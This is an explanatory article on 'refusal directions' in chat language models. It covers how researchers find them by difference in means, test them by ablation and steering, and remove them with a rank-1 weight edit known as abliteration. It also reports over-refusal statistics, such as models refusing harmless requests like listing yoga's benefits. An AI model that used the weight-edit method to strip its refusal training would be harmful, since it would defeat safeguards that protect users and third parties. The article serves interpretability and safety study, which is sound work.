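# Refusal directions in language models and the weight edits that remove them

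## Refusals, abstentions and the parts of a language model

A refusal is a reply in which a language model declines to do what the user asked, usually because the request seems harmful. Developers train chat models to refuse, and in many of these models the decision depends largely on one direction, or a few, in the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* for 13 open-weight chat models (models whose parameters anyone can download and alter) with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made refusals of harmful requests much rarer, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous". A small change to a model's weights has the same effect as removing the direction.

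The claim that refusal has a single direction is now in dispute. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found that different kinds of refusal correspond to different directions.

### Kinds of abstention

A model may decline to answer for reasons other than harm, and the general term for this is abstention. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), groups the reasons for abstaining by whether they concern the query, the model's knowledge, or human values. It gives each of the three a score between 0 and 1. The score $a(x)$ measures how answerable the query $x$ is, $c(x,y)$ measures the model's confidence in a draft reply $y$, and $h(x,y)$ measures how well the query and reply accord with human values. An ideal system abstains if any score is 0 and answers in full if all are 1. Otherwise, it combines the scores by a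 rule its designer chooses. In this framework, a safety refusal is an abstention caused by a low $h$.

A model that declines to write a defamatory article about a president gives a safety refusal. The other grounds for declining have nothing to do with misuse. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an unclear request, in which an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight. A model may also lack the ability to do what is asked, such as when a text-only model is asked to telephone a restaurant, or the knowledge, such as when someone asks for the result of a match played after the model's training data ended.

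Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless prompts that share vocabulary with harmful ones, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%, which the researchers attributed to oversensitivity to particular words. Recent models differ widely. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) found that GPT-OSS-20B refused 32% and 45% of the harmless prompts in two multilingual test sets, while Gemma-4-31B refused 3% and 8%. These rates may be too high, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the labels that marked a prompt as harmless.

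That low agreement points to a real difficulty, since deciding what counts as over-refusal is partly a moral question. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked 18 model configurations to help get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority, and the models refused 75.4% of the time. In 57.5% of cases, the replies engaged with the reason the rule did not deserve to be obeyed. Someone who thinks a model should never help break rules would count these refusals as proper safety refusals, but Pattison and Manuali count them as failures.

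The wording of a reply also doesn't settle which kind it is. Röttger and colleagues note that "cannot" in a refusal often means "will not". In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 200 harmful requests each and sorted the refusals by the reason the model gave: lack of capability, the developer's rules, or the wrongness of the act. Most models gave mainly ethical reasons. But the scheme needs the lack-of-capability category even for harmful requests, because a model can phrase a safety refusal as inability.

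Models' behaviour gives some reason to treat safety refusals separately from other abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues tested one open family of models at successive stages of training and found that abstention improved in most situations but got worse on questions that lacked necessary context. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from. Wen and colleagues found that researchers disagree about whether a model can learn abstention as one general skill. The claim that a single mechanism produces every refusal and abstention therefore needs its own evidence, although these findings do not show how many mechanisms a network contains.

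### How post-training teaches a model to refuse

A language model begins as a base model, trained on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Base models rarely refuse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base version of Llama 2 7B and got harmful answers to 68.6% of them, while the chat version gave no harmful answers. The difference comes from post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant.

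The first stage is normally supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. The training set $\mathcal{D}$ mixes ordinary requests and good answers with harmful requests and refusals, and training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\;\sum_{t}\, -\log p_\theta\big(y_t \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the $t$-th token of the example reply $y$, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens before it. The loss falls as the model assigns more probability to the example replies. Few refusals may be enough. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a result by Bianchi and colleagues that training on examples that are about 5% refusals often produces safe replies to about 95% of harmful prompts.

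A test by Qi and colleagues suggests why so little can have such a large effect. They started the replies of the base Llama 2 7B model with a refusal phrase such as "I cannot" and let the model continue. The share of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had evidently learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal, so post-training mainly had to add the tendency to begin one.

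In later stages, preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt to make the better one more likely, while reinforcement learning trains the model on scores for replies it produces itself. The stages vary between models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. When Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on refusals and harmless answers, its unsafe answers to one set of harmful prompts fell from 15.9% to 1.7%, but over-refusal on the matching harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to 14.1%. Preference training then lowered over-refusal to 5.3%, with unsafe answers at 2.0%. In Olmo 3 7B, over-refusal rose from 2.7% to 28.4% after fine-tuning, and preference training lowered it only to 19.8%.

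*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI moved from training models to either comply fully or refuse outright to training them to give three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each reply receives the reward $r = h \cdot s$, the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1. An unsafe reply with $s = 0$ gets no reward however helpful it is, and a safe but unhelpful one with $h = 0.1$ gets at most 0.1. OpenAI used this method for GPT-5. Most experiments on refusal directions count each reply as either a refusal or not, which suits such a model less well than it suited the chat models of 2023 and 2024.

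### One token's path through the network

Nearly all chat models are transformers or close relatives of them. An embedding table first turns each token, such as "her" in the dog owner's question, into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. In Nemotron 3 Nano, which combines transformer layers with layers of other designs, each vector has 2,688 numbers. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream at the token's position. The residual stream is a running total to which every layer adds its output.

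Each layer of a standard transformer makes two additions. Its attention block reads the residual stream at the current position and at all earlier ones, and adds a vector that it computes from them; in this way information from "dog" can reach "her". Its feed-forward block, also called an MLP, reads only the current position and adds a second vector. Arditi and colleagues write the two steps as

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big),$$

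where $x_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ on entry to layer $l$, and $\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}$ is its state between the two additions. The equations leave out normalisation and the encoding of word order. Substituting each step into the next gives the state after the last layer $L$:

$$x_i^{(L+1)} = \mathrm{Embed}(t_i) + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big) + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)\Big].$$

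The final vector is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the blocks. Each block produces its output through its last matrix, called the output projection. The unembedding then converts the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

A chat template formats a conversation as one continuous string for the chat model. Typically, one marker opens the user's turn, a second closes it after the message, and a third opens the assistant's turn. Arditi and colleagues call all the template tokens after the message post-instruction tokens, and they look for the refusal direction at those positions.

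There are good reasons to look at the post-instruction tokens. Attention reaches only backwards, so only the last token of the message and the positions after it can draw on the whole message. Unlike that last token, the post-instruction tokens come from the template and are the same whatever the user wrote. If the activations there (the numbers in the residual stream) differ between two prompts, the difference must come from the messages or their length. The model also computes the first token of its reply from the last of these positions, so the information that determines whether the reply starts with "Sure" or "I cannot" must be present there by the final layer. Joad and colleagues treat the token just before the reply as the model's "decision state", though they add that signals about harm may already be present at the end of the user's text.

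The first tokens of a reply matter so much because refusals are formulaic. When Qi and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat harmful instructions, 96.1% of its replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also compared chat and base models token by token along harmful answers, using the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and small afterwards. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current models the same way but presents a training method that has the model write an assessment of the request first. The divergence then spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision that follows it. Models that reason in writing before they answer, as GPT-5 does, may also decide whether to refuse some way into their own text, so the last template token is a less obvious place to look for that decision.

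### Directions, projection and rank

A vector with two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper, and everything below works the same way for vectors with thousands of numbers. In this example, the activation is $x = (2, 1)$ and the direction of interest is $r = (3, 4)$. The length of $r$ is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, and dividing $r$ by its length gives the unit vector $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has the same direction as $r$ and length 1.

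The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results: $\hat r \cdot x = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. This is how far $x$ extends along $\hat r$. The projection of $x$ onto $\hat r$ is the part of $x$ in that direction, $2\hat r = (1.2, 1.6)$. Subtracting it removes that part and leaves the rest of $x$ unchanged. The result is $(0.8, -0.6)$, whose dot product with $\hat r$ is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$. Directional ablation applies this operation to activations.

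A matrix is a table of numbers that turns one vector into another, and the one that projects onto $\hat r$ is

$$\hat r \hat r^{\mathsf T} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix turns $(2,1)$ into $(1.2, 1.6)$, as expected. Its second column is the first multiplied by $4/3$, so every output lies on the line through $\hat r$. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take, so this one has rank 1. A low-rank edit adds a matrix of small rank to a weight matrix, which changes the output along only a few directions, even if the weight matrix has millions of entries.

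Whether such an edit can target a single behaviour depends on how the network stores what it has computed. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent features, or concepts, as directions in activation space. An activation is then roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, where each weight is the strength of that feature. Arditi and colleagues call the idea "widely hypothesized" and list studies that found directions for truth, humour, sentiment, topic and harmlessness. These findings support the hypothesis for those features, but they do not establish that every feature is represented as a direction or that each has a separate one.

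Even where the hypothesis holds, directions can overlap. Suppose one feature lies along $(1, 0)$ and another along $(0.6, 0.8)$. An activation that contains only the second feature still has a dot product of 0.6 with the first direction. Removing the first direction would leave $(0, 0.8)$ and so damage the second feature too.

Researchers had methods for finding and using such directions before anyone tied refusal to a single direction across many models. In 2023, Zou and colleagues, who called their approach representation engineering, and Panickssery and colleagues, who worked on contrastive steering, derived directions from pairs of contrasting prompts and used them to steer model outputs. Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. Turner and colleagues did similar work the same year. Arditi and colleagues adopted the contrasting prompts and the practice of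 subtracting one average activation from another, and applied both to refusal in five families of chat models.

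## How a refusal direction is found and tested

To find a refusal direction, researchers run a model on two sets of prompts, one that it mostly refuses and one that it mostly answers, and average the activations for each set. The difference between the averages is a vector that points from the answered prompts towards the refused ones. This alone does not show that the vector affects refusal, so Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from the activations in one test, added it in another, and looked at how the replies changed.

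### The difference in means

The difference in means is the mean activation on one set of prompts minus the mean on another. For layer $l$ and token position $i$, Arditi and colleagues compute

$$\mu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad \nu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}.$$

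Here $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the residual stream at layer $l$ and position $i$ when the model processes prompt $t$, and $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of prompts in a set. Both sets had 128 prompts.

Suppose the residual stream holds only three numbers and each set contains two prompts. The harmful prompts give the activations $(4, 6, 0)$ and $(6, 6, 2)$, with mean $(5, 6, 1)$. The harmless prompts give $(1, 2, 2)$ and $(3, 2, 0)$, with mean $(2, 2, 1)$. Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives $r = (3, 4, 0)$, which has length 5, so the unit direction is $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The component along $\hat r$ is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 6 = 7.8$ for the harmful mean and $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2.8$ for the harmless mean. These differ by 5, the length of $r$, so $r$ gives the distance between the two means as well as the direction in which they differ.

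The third number varies from prompt to prompt but averages 1 in both sets, so it cancels. In a real model, the topics and wording of individual prompts should cancel in the same way if the two sets differ only in harm. Any other consistent difference between the sets, such as prompt length, ends up in $r$. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore matched the harmful and harmless prompts in *Skin-Deep* by token count.

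The direction seems to depend little on the particular sample of prompts. Joad and colleagues recomputed a difference in means from 100 small random subsets of their prompts and compared each result with the direction from the full set. They measured similarity by the cosine, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosines averaged 0.96, and none was below 0.90.

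The choice of which prompts to contrast matters much more. Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful prompts with harmless ones, whereas *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) contrasted prompts that a model refused with prompts that it did not. The two methods should give similar directions if the model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, but otherwise the directions can differ. Joad and colleagues compared two directions that both started from answered harmless prompts. One led to refused harmless prompts and the other to refused harmful prompts, and the cosine between them was only about 0.12. A difference in means therefore describes one contrast, and calling it a refusal direction is justified only if it is shown to affect refusals.

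### Removing and adding the direction

Directional ablation sets the component of an activation along $\hat r$ to zero:

$$x' = x - \hat r \hat r^{\mathsf T} x.$$

In the toy case, removing $7.8\,\hat r = (4.68, 6.24, 0)$ from the harmful mean leaves $(0.32, -0.24, 1)$. Removing $2.8\,\hat r = (1.68, 2.24, 0)$ from the harmless mean leaves the same vector, because the two means differed only along $\hat r$.

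Removing the component along $\hat r$ once may not be enough, because every later block can add it back. Arditi and colleagues therefore remove it at every token position and twice in each layer, once before the attention block and once before the feed-forward block, so that neither block's input has a component along $\hat r$. Editing the model's weights can achieve the same thing without intervening while the model runs.

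Activation addition is a form of steering that uses the whole vector, including its length:

$$x' = x + r.$$

Arditi and colleagues add $r$ at every token position, but only in the layer it came from. In the toy case, this moves the harmless mean $(2, 2, 1)$ to the harmful mean $(5, 6, 1)$. The harmless prompt at $(1, 2, 2)$ moves to $(4, 6, 2)$, and its component along $\hat r$ becomes 7.2, the same as one of the harmful prompts.

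Subtracting $r$ can also stop refusals, since it moves the harmful mean to the harmless one, but it shifts the harmless mean further than ablation does. Subtraction moves the harmless mean to $(-1, -2, 1)$, far from any of the prompts, and changes its component from 2.8 to $-2.2$. Ablation changes that component from 2.8 to 0. In Llama 3 8B, Arditi and colleagues found that both methods nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests. They also measured the loss on replies that the unmodified model had written to harmless prompts. A higher loss means that the changed model assigns those replies a lower probability. The loss rose from 0.195 to 0.213 with ablation and to 0.441 with subtraction.

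### Choosing among the candidates

Each combination of layer and post-instruction token (a template token between the user's message and the reply) gives its own difference in means, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens has 160 candidates. They differ because the residual stream changes as it passes through the network. In early layers, the residual stream at the template tokens may not yet contain enough information from the message, and in the last layers it is close to determining the next word. *COSMIC* (2025), a later paper on selecting refusal directions, also uses the post-instruction tokens and gives as one reason that activations there carry less information about the concepts in the prompt.

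A direction can separate harmful from harmless prompts without affecting the reply, so the simplest method, picking the candidate that separates them best, can fail. In the toy case, the first number is 4 or 6 for the harmful prompts and 1 or 3 for the harmless ones, so it separates the two sets perfectly. But if the later layers used only the second number to produce a refusal, setting the first to zero would not change the reply.

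Experiments show that a direction can separate harmful from harmless prompts well and still have limited effect on the model's behaviour. Lee and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The probe for Gemma 2 9B was right 93% of the time, but removing the difference in means from the layer where the prompts separated most lowered refusals only from 96% to 92%. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that two versions of one probe separated the prompts equally well, but the direction from one had half as much effect on the model's behaviour as the direction from the other.

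Arditi and colleagues therefore chose among the candidates by their effects on behaviour. To avoid generating a full reply for every candidate and prompt, they estimated the chance of a refusal from the first token alone. If $P$ is the total probability of the tokens that usually open the model's refusals, such as "I" in "I cannot", their measure is the log-odds

$$m = \log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

The score $m$ is 0 when $P$ is 0.5, about 4.6 when $P$ is 0.99 and about $-4.6$ when $P$ is 0.01. The researchers looked for the candidate direction whose removal most lowered the average $m$ on harmful validation prompts. Adding the candidate also had to make the model likely to refuse harmless prompts, and removing it had to leave the next-token probabilities on harmless prompts nearly unchanged.

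The researchers excluded candidate directions from the last layers because a direction there might represent the word "I" rather than refusal, and removing it would only prevent the model from writing its usual opening. After a weight edit equivalent to removing the chosen direction, Llama 3 8B could still write a standard refusal sentence when asked for that exact sentence, which suggests that removing the chosen directions does more than block the usual opening.

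### The experiment on 13 chat models

Arditi and colleagues applied the procedure to four Qwen, two Yi, two Gemma, three Llama 2 and two Llama 3 models. The Qwen and Yi developers had trained their models to refuse by fine-tuning, and the other developers had used preference training. The ablation test used 100 harmful instructions in ten categories, including fraud, disinformation and invasion of privacy. The addition test used 100 harmless instructions. The researchers had not used any of these instructions to compute or choose a direction. This matters because a direction picked as the best of many candidates is likely to look better on the prompts used to pick it than on new ones.

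Two scores measured the results. The refusal score counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any of a dozen stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The safety score counts a reply as safe if Llama Guard 2, a classifier trained to detect harmful content, finds none. The scores can disagree. When asked to prove that the Earth is flat, one modified model explained that it is round, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. Another model began with a refusal phrase and then gave a harmful answer.

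Without intervention, the models refused nearly all harmful instructions. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. In Llama 3 8B, the refusal score fell from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. At least 14% of the replies were therefore safe even though they contained no refusal phrase, so the refusal score alone would overstate how often the model complied. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the 0.15 safety score is about 0.04.

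Adding the direction had the opposite effect, making Gemma 7B refuse harmless requests. When asked for the benefits of yoga, it normally listed better flexibility, less back pain and so on, but with the direction added it refused. It also refused to list some verbs in the present continuous, on the grounds that this would be "illegal and unethical". The model evidently produced a justification for refusing even when nothing in the request supported one.

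Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as an existence proof. They say their method for extracting the direction relies on several heuristics and is probably not the best one, and that the result may not hold for untested models, particularly larger or proprietary ones. They also say it is unclear what the direction represents, which might be harm, danger, or something with no simple name. They call it a refusal direction only because of what it does.

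### What the two tests establish

The case for a causal role rests on four premises:

1. If a model stops refusing harmful requests when the direction is absent, those refusals depended on the direction.
2. The models refused far fewer harmful requests when the direction was absent.
3. If a model refuses harmless requests when the direction is added, the direction is enough to cause a refusal.
4. The models refused harmless requests when the direction was added.

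Together, these premises imply that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal, at least for most of the prompts in the experiment. The second and fourth are experimental results. The first and third are more open to doubt, because removing or adding a direction might change refusals for some other reason.

Removing the direction might break the model, and a model that writes gibberish does not refuse either. The safety score helps rule this out, because a classifier should rate gibberish as safe, but it rated most of Llama 3 8B's replies as unsafe. As another control, Lee and colleagues removed a random direction from each of six models, and refusal rates stayed close to their original levels.

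Breakage does occur in some networks. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, applied directional ablation to a model from the RWKV family, which are recurrent networks and not transformers, and got strings of random characters. They argue that the method wrongly treats zero as the normal level of a feature. In the toy case, harmless prompts have an average component of 2.8 along $\hat r$, so ablation pushes them below their usual level as well. Their alternative sets the component to the harmless average and then adds a chosen multiple $\alpha$ of $r$:

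$$x' = x - \hat r \hat r^{\mathsf T} x + \hat r \hat r^{\mathsf T} \nu + \alpha r.$$

With $\alpha = 0$, both toy means become $(2, 2, 1)$, the harmless mean, and with $\alpha = 1$, both become $(5, 6, 1)$, the harmful mean. The RWKV model wrote coherent text under this version. In Llama 3 8B, $\alpha$ largely determined whether the model refused, for both harmful and harmless prompts. This test supports the causal claim better than ablation does because the component stays close to levels that occur in normal use.

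Even when the removal is clean, the change in behaviour might come from damage to another feature that overlaps with $\hat r$. The test also does not show that refusal depends on a single direction, because other directions may be necessary too.

When adding a direction makes a model refuse, the cause might be the size of the push rather than its direction. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a control for this in Gemma 2 9B. Raising 250 internal features associated with refusals on safety grounds made the model refuse 8 of 50 harmless questions, including one about learning Spanish, which it called "potentially dangerous". Raising 250 features associated with replies such as "I'm a large language model, so I can't" produced 7 refusals. Raising random features by a matching amount produced none in 150 trials, so the effect, though modest, depended on which features were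 raised.

Other directions can pass the addition test. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), adding a direction for the harmfulness of a request made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless instructions, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. We therefore can't tell from a successful addition what the direction represents, since adding a direction for anything that normally leads the model to refuse should have this effect.

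The direction is also sufficient to cause refusal only in a network that has learned to respond to it. Arditi and colleagues measured how closely the activations of four base models aligned with the refusal directions of the matching chat models. As in the chat models, the alignment was high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones, although base models rarely refuse anything. Arditi and colleagues suggest that post-training uses a direction that already exists in the base model. Neither test shows how the network computes the component along the direction. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* makes this point about its own direction, which shows where the model writes its commitment to refuse but not which earlier parts of the network produce it.

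### Repetitions on later models

Researchers have since repeated all or part of the experiment on other open-weight models, because they need access to the activations. Marshall and colleagues tested their version on ten models, including Llama 3 70B. Lee and colleagues removed the difference in means from six models and counted refusals of 100 harmful requests:

| Model | No change | Difference in means removed | Random direction removed |
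|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96% | 92% | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86% | 68% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 31% | 13% | 28% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 22% | 6% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4% | 2% | 5% |

The drop in refusals was clearly larger than expected by chance in Qwen 2.5, Mistral v0.2 and SOLAR. In Llama 3.1, removing the difference in means had no effect, but removing the direction in which the activations varied most lowered refusals from 14% to 2%. These results are much weaker than those of Arditi and colleagues, but the tests differed. Lee and colleagues took the direction from the layer where prompts separated most and removed it only there, so later layers could restore it. Two of the models also refused so rarely before the direction was removed that their refusals could not fall much. The table is better evidence that separation is a poor basis for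 choosing a direction than that these models have no refusal direction.

Epifantsev and colleagues extracted refusal directions from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and tested them by removing and adding them. They also compared questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security in two formats. The models often refused a question in open form but almost never refused it as multiple choice. In Llama 3.1, the activations for frequently refused questions had a cosine with the refusal direction of about 0.11 to 0.12 in open form and less than 0.04 as multiple choice, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The component along the direction therefore varied with this model's tendency to refuse, even when the subject of the question stayed the same. The pattern in Qwen3 was much weaker, and Epifantsev and colleagues treat it as only suggestive.

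In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four models that reason in writing before they reply: Qwen3 8B, GPT-OSS-20B, and versions of Llama 8B and Qwen 7B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They contrasted prompts that a model consistently refused with prompts that it consistently answered, averaging the activations over either the tokens at the end of the prompt or all of the written reasoning. Ablating the resulting direction made all four models comply more often with harmful requests. But it worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning tasks typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value.

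The written reasoning may explain some of the difference. Yamaguchi and colleagues had each model reason about the same prompt five times, then sampled five replies from each piece of reasoning. Replies that followed the same reasoning agreed much more often than replies to the same prompt in general, so the model had not always decided whether to refuse before it began to reason. In the Llama-based model, the decision often depended on the first sentence of the reasoning, while in GPT-OSS-20B it formed more gradually.

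*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) separates the effects of the activations and the written reasoning more directly. Steering a reasoning model away from refusal worked less well when its existing reasoning was kept fixed than when the model could rewrite it under steering. The paper also tests reasoning written under steering without any further steering, to measure the effect of the reasoning alone on the reply. It concludes that the activations and the written reasoning jointly determine whether the model refuses. A likely explanation is that the model processes its own reasoning as ordinary text, so reasoning that supports a refusal can lead to one even when the component along $\hat r$ is zero.

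## How a low-rank weight edit removes a direction

Directional ablation requires intervening at every token while the model runs. Arditi and colleagues get the same result by changing the weights once, which they call weight orthogonalisation. The method is popularly known as abliteration.

### The edit to one matrix

Each block adds a vector $Wz$ to the residual stream, where $W$ is the block's output projection and $z$ is the vector that the rest of the block has computed. Removing the part of this addition along the unit vector $\hat r$ gives

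$$Wz - \hat r\hat r^{\mathsf T}(Wz) = \big(W - \hat r\hat r^{\mathsf T}W\big)z.$$

The right-hand side is a fixed matrix applied to $z$, so we can compute that matrix in advance and store it in place of $W$:

$$W' = W - \hat r\hat r^{\mathsf T}W.$$

As Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, explain, the two steps merge because the output projection and the removal are both linear. The edited matrix cannot write along $\hat r$ for any input. Since $\hat r$ has length 1, $\hat r^{\mathsf T}\hat r = 1$, and therefore

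$$\hat r^{\mathsf T}W' = \hat r^{\mathsf T}W - (\hat r^{\mathsf T}\hat r)\,\hat r^{\mathsf T}W = 0.$$

As a small example, suppose the direction is $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and the matrix has columns $(1, 2, 0)$ and $(2, 0, 1)$. The dot products of the columns with $\hat r$ are 2.2 and 1.2. Subtracting $2.2\,\hat r = (1.32, 1.76, 0)$ from the first column leaves $(-0.32, 0.24, 0)$, and subtracting $1.2\,\hat r = (0.72, 0.96, 0)$ from the second leaves $(1.28, -0.96, 1)$. Both new columns are at right angles to $\hat r$. Every output of a matrix is a weighted sum of its columns, so every output of the edited matrix is also at right angles to $\hat r$. For the input $z = (1, 1)$, the edit changes the output from $(3, 2, 1)$ to $(0.96, -0.72, 1)$, which reduces the component along $\hat r$ from 3.4 to 0.

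The part that the edit subtracts is

$$\hat r\hat r^{\mathsf T}W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.32 & 0.72 \\ 1.76 & 0.96 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2.2 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both columns are multiples of $\hat r$, so this matrix has rank 1. The edit has rank 1 for any $W$ that writes along $\hat r$ at all, because $\hat r^{\mathsf T}W$ is always a single row of numbers. A rank-1 edit can still change many entries. It changes four of the six here, and in a square matrix with 2,688 rows it could change all 7.2 million, although two lists of 2,688 numbers would determine every change.

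The low-rank matrix in this edit is the projector $\hat r\hat r^{\mathsf T}$, which has rank 1 and keeps only the part of a vector along $\hat r$. The edit multiplies $W$ by $I - \hat r\hat r^{\mathsf T}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, to give $W' = (I - \hat r\hat r^{\mathsf T})W$. This factor removes only the part along $\hat r$, so in a residual stream of 2,688 numbers it has rank 2,687. Multiplying $W$ by $\hat r\hat r^{\mathsf T}$ alone would do the opposite, because the block could then write only along $\hat r$.

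For a given input, the edited matrix gives the same output as before in every direction orthogonal to $\hat r$. But later blocks read a residual stream that lacks the component along $\hat r$, so their outputs can change in any direction.

### Why the edit equals ablation at run time

Arditi and colleagues prove the equivalence one matrix at a time. They assume that ablation has already removed earlier contributions along $\hat r$ from the residual stream, and show that editing the next matrix then has the same effect as ablating after it. Induction over the blocks removes the need for that assumption.

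Write $P = I - \hat r\hat r^{\mathsf T}$. Two facts about $P$ are enough for the proof: $\hat r^{\mathsf T}P = 0$, and $Px = x$ for any $x$ with no component along $\hat r$. Number the blocks in the order in which they add to the residual stream, so that a model with $L$ layers has $2L$ of them. Let $s_k$ be the residual stream at all positions after block $k$, let $g_k$ be everything that block $k$ computes before its output projection $W_k$, and let $b_k$ be its output bias, a constant vector that some models add. The embeddings are $e$. With ablation at run time, the original model computes

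$$s_0 = Pe, \qquad s_k = P\big(s_{k-1} + W_k\,g_k(s_{k-1}) + b_k\big).$$

The edited model has $P$ built into its embeddings, output projections and biases, and nobody intervenes while it runs:

$$s'_0 = Pe, \qquad s'_k = s'_{k-1} + PW_k\,g_k(s'_{k-1}) + Pb_k.$$

The claim is that $s_k = s'_k$ for every $k$, and that neither has a component along $\hat r$. For $k = 0$, both states are $Pe$, and $\hat r^{\mathsf T}Pe = 0$. Now suppose the claim holds for $k-1$. Then $Ps_{k-1} = s_{k-1}$, and multiplying out the run-time formula gives

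$$s_k = s_{k-1} + PW_k\,g_k(s_{k-1}) + Pb_k.$$

This is the formula for the edited model with the same previous state, so $s_k = s'_k$. All three terms are at right angles to $\hat r$, so their sum is too. The claim therefore holds after every block. Since the final vector is the same in both models, the unembedding gives the same probabilities for the next token. The same argument applies each time a token is added to both inputs, so the models also generate the same replies if they select tokens in the same way.

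The proof puts no condition on $g_k$. Arditi and colleagues leave normalisation and the encoding of word order out of their equations, but the result still holds if these operate inside a block, before its output projection. The conditions concern what happens from the output projection onwards:

- The edit covers everything that writes to the residual stream, including any output biases. If one matrix keeps its component along $\hat r$, the run-time version would remove that component and the edited model would not.
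- All the matrices use the same $\hat r$. With a different direction for each layer, an early block could write along a direction that only a later block's edit removes, and the later edit does nothing to what is already in the stream.
- The output of $W_k$ enters the stream by plain addition, with no normalisation in between that could tilt it back towards $\hat r$.
- The removal is complete. If each step removed only half the component, the run-time version would halve an early contribution again after every block, while the edited weights would halve it once.
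- The run-time version also ablates the final state. If it ablates only the inputs of the blocks, whatever the last feed-forward block adds along $\hat r$ still reaches the unembedding.

Even then the equality is exact only in exact arithmetic, because computers round weights and activations to a limited number of digits.

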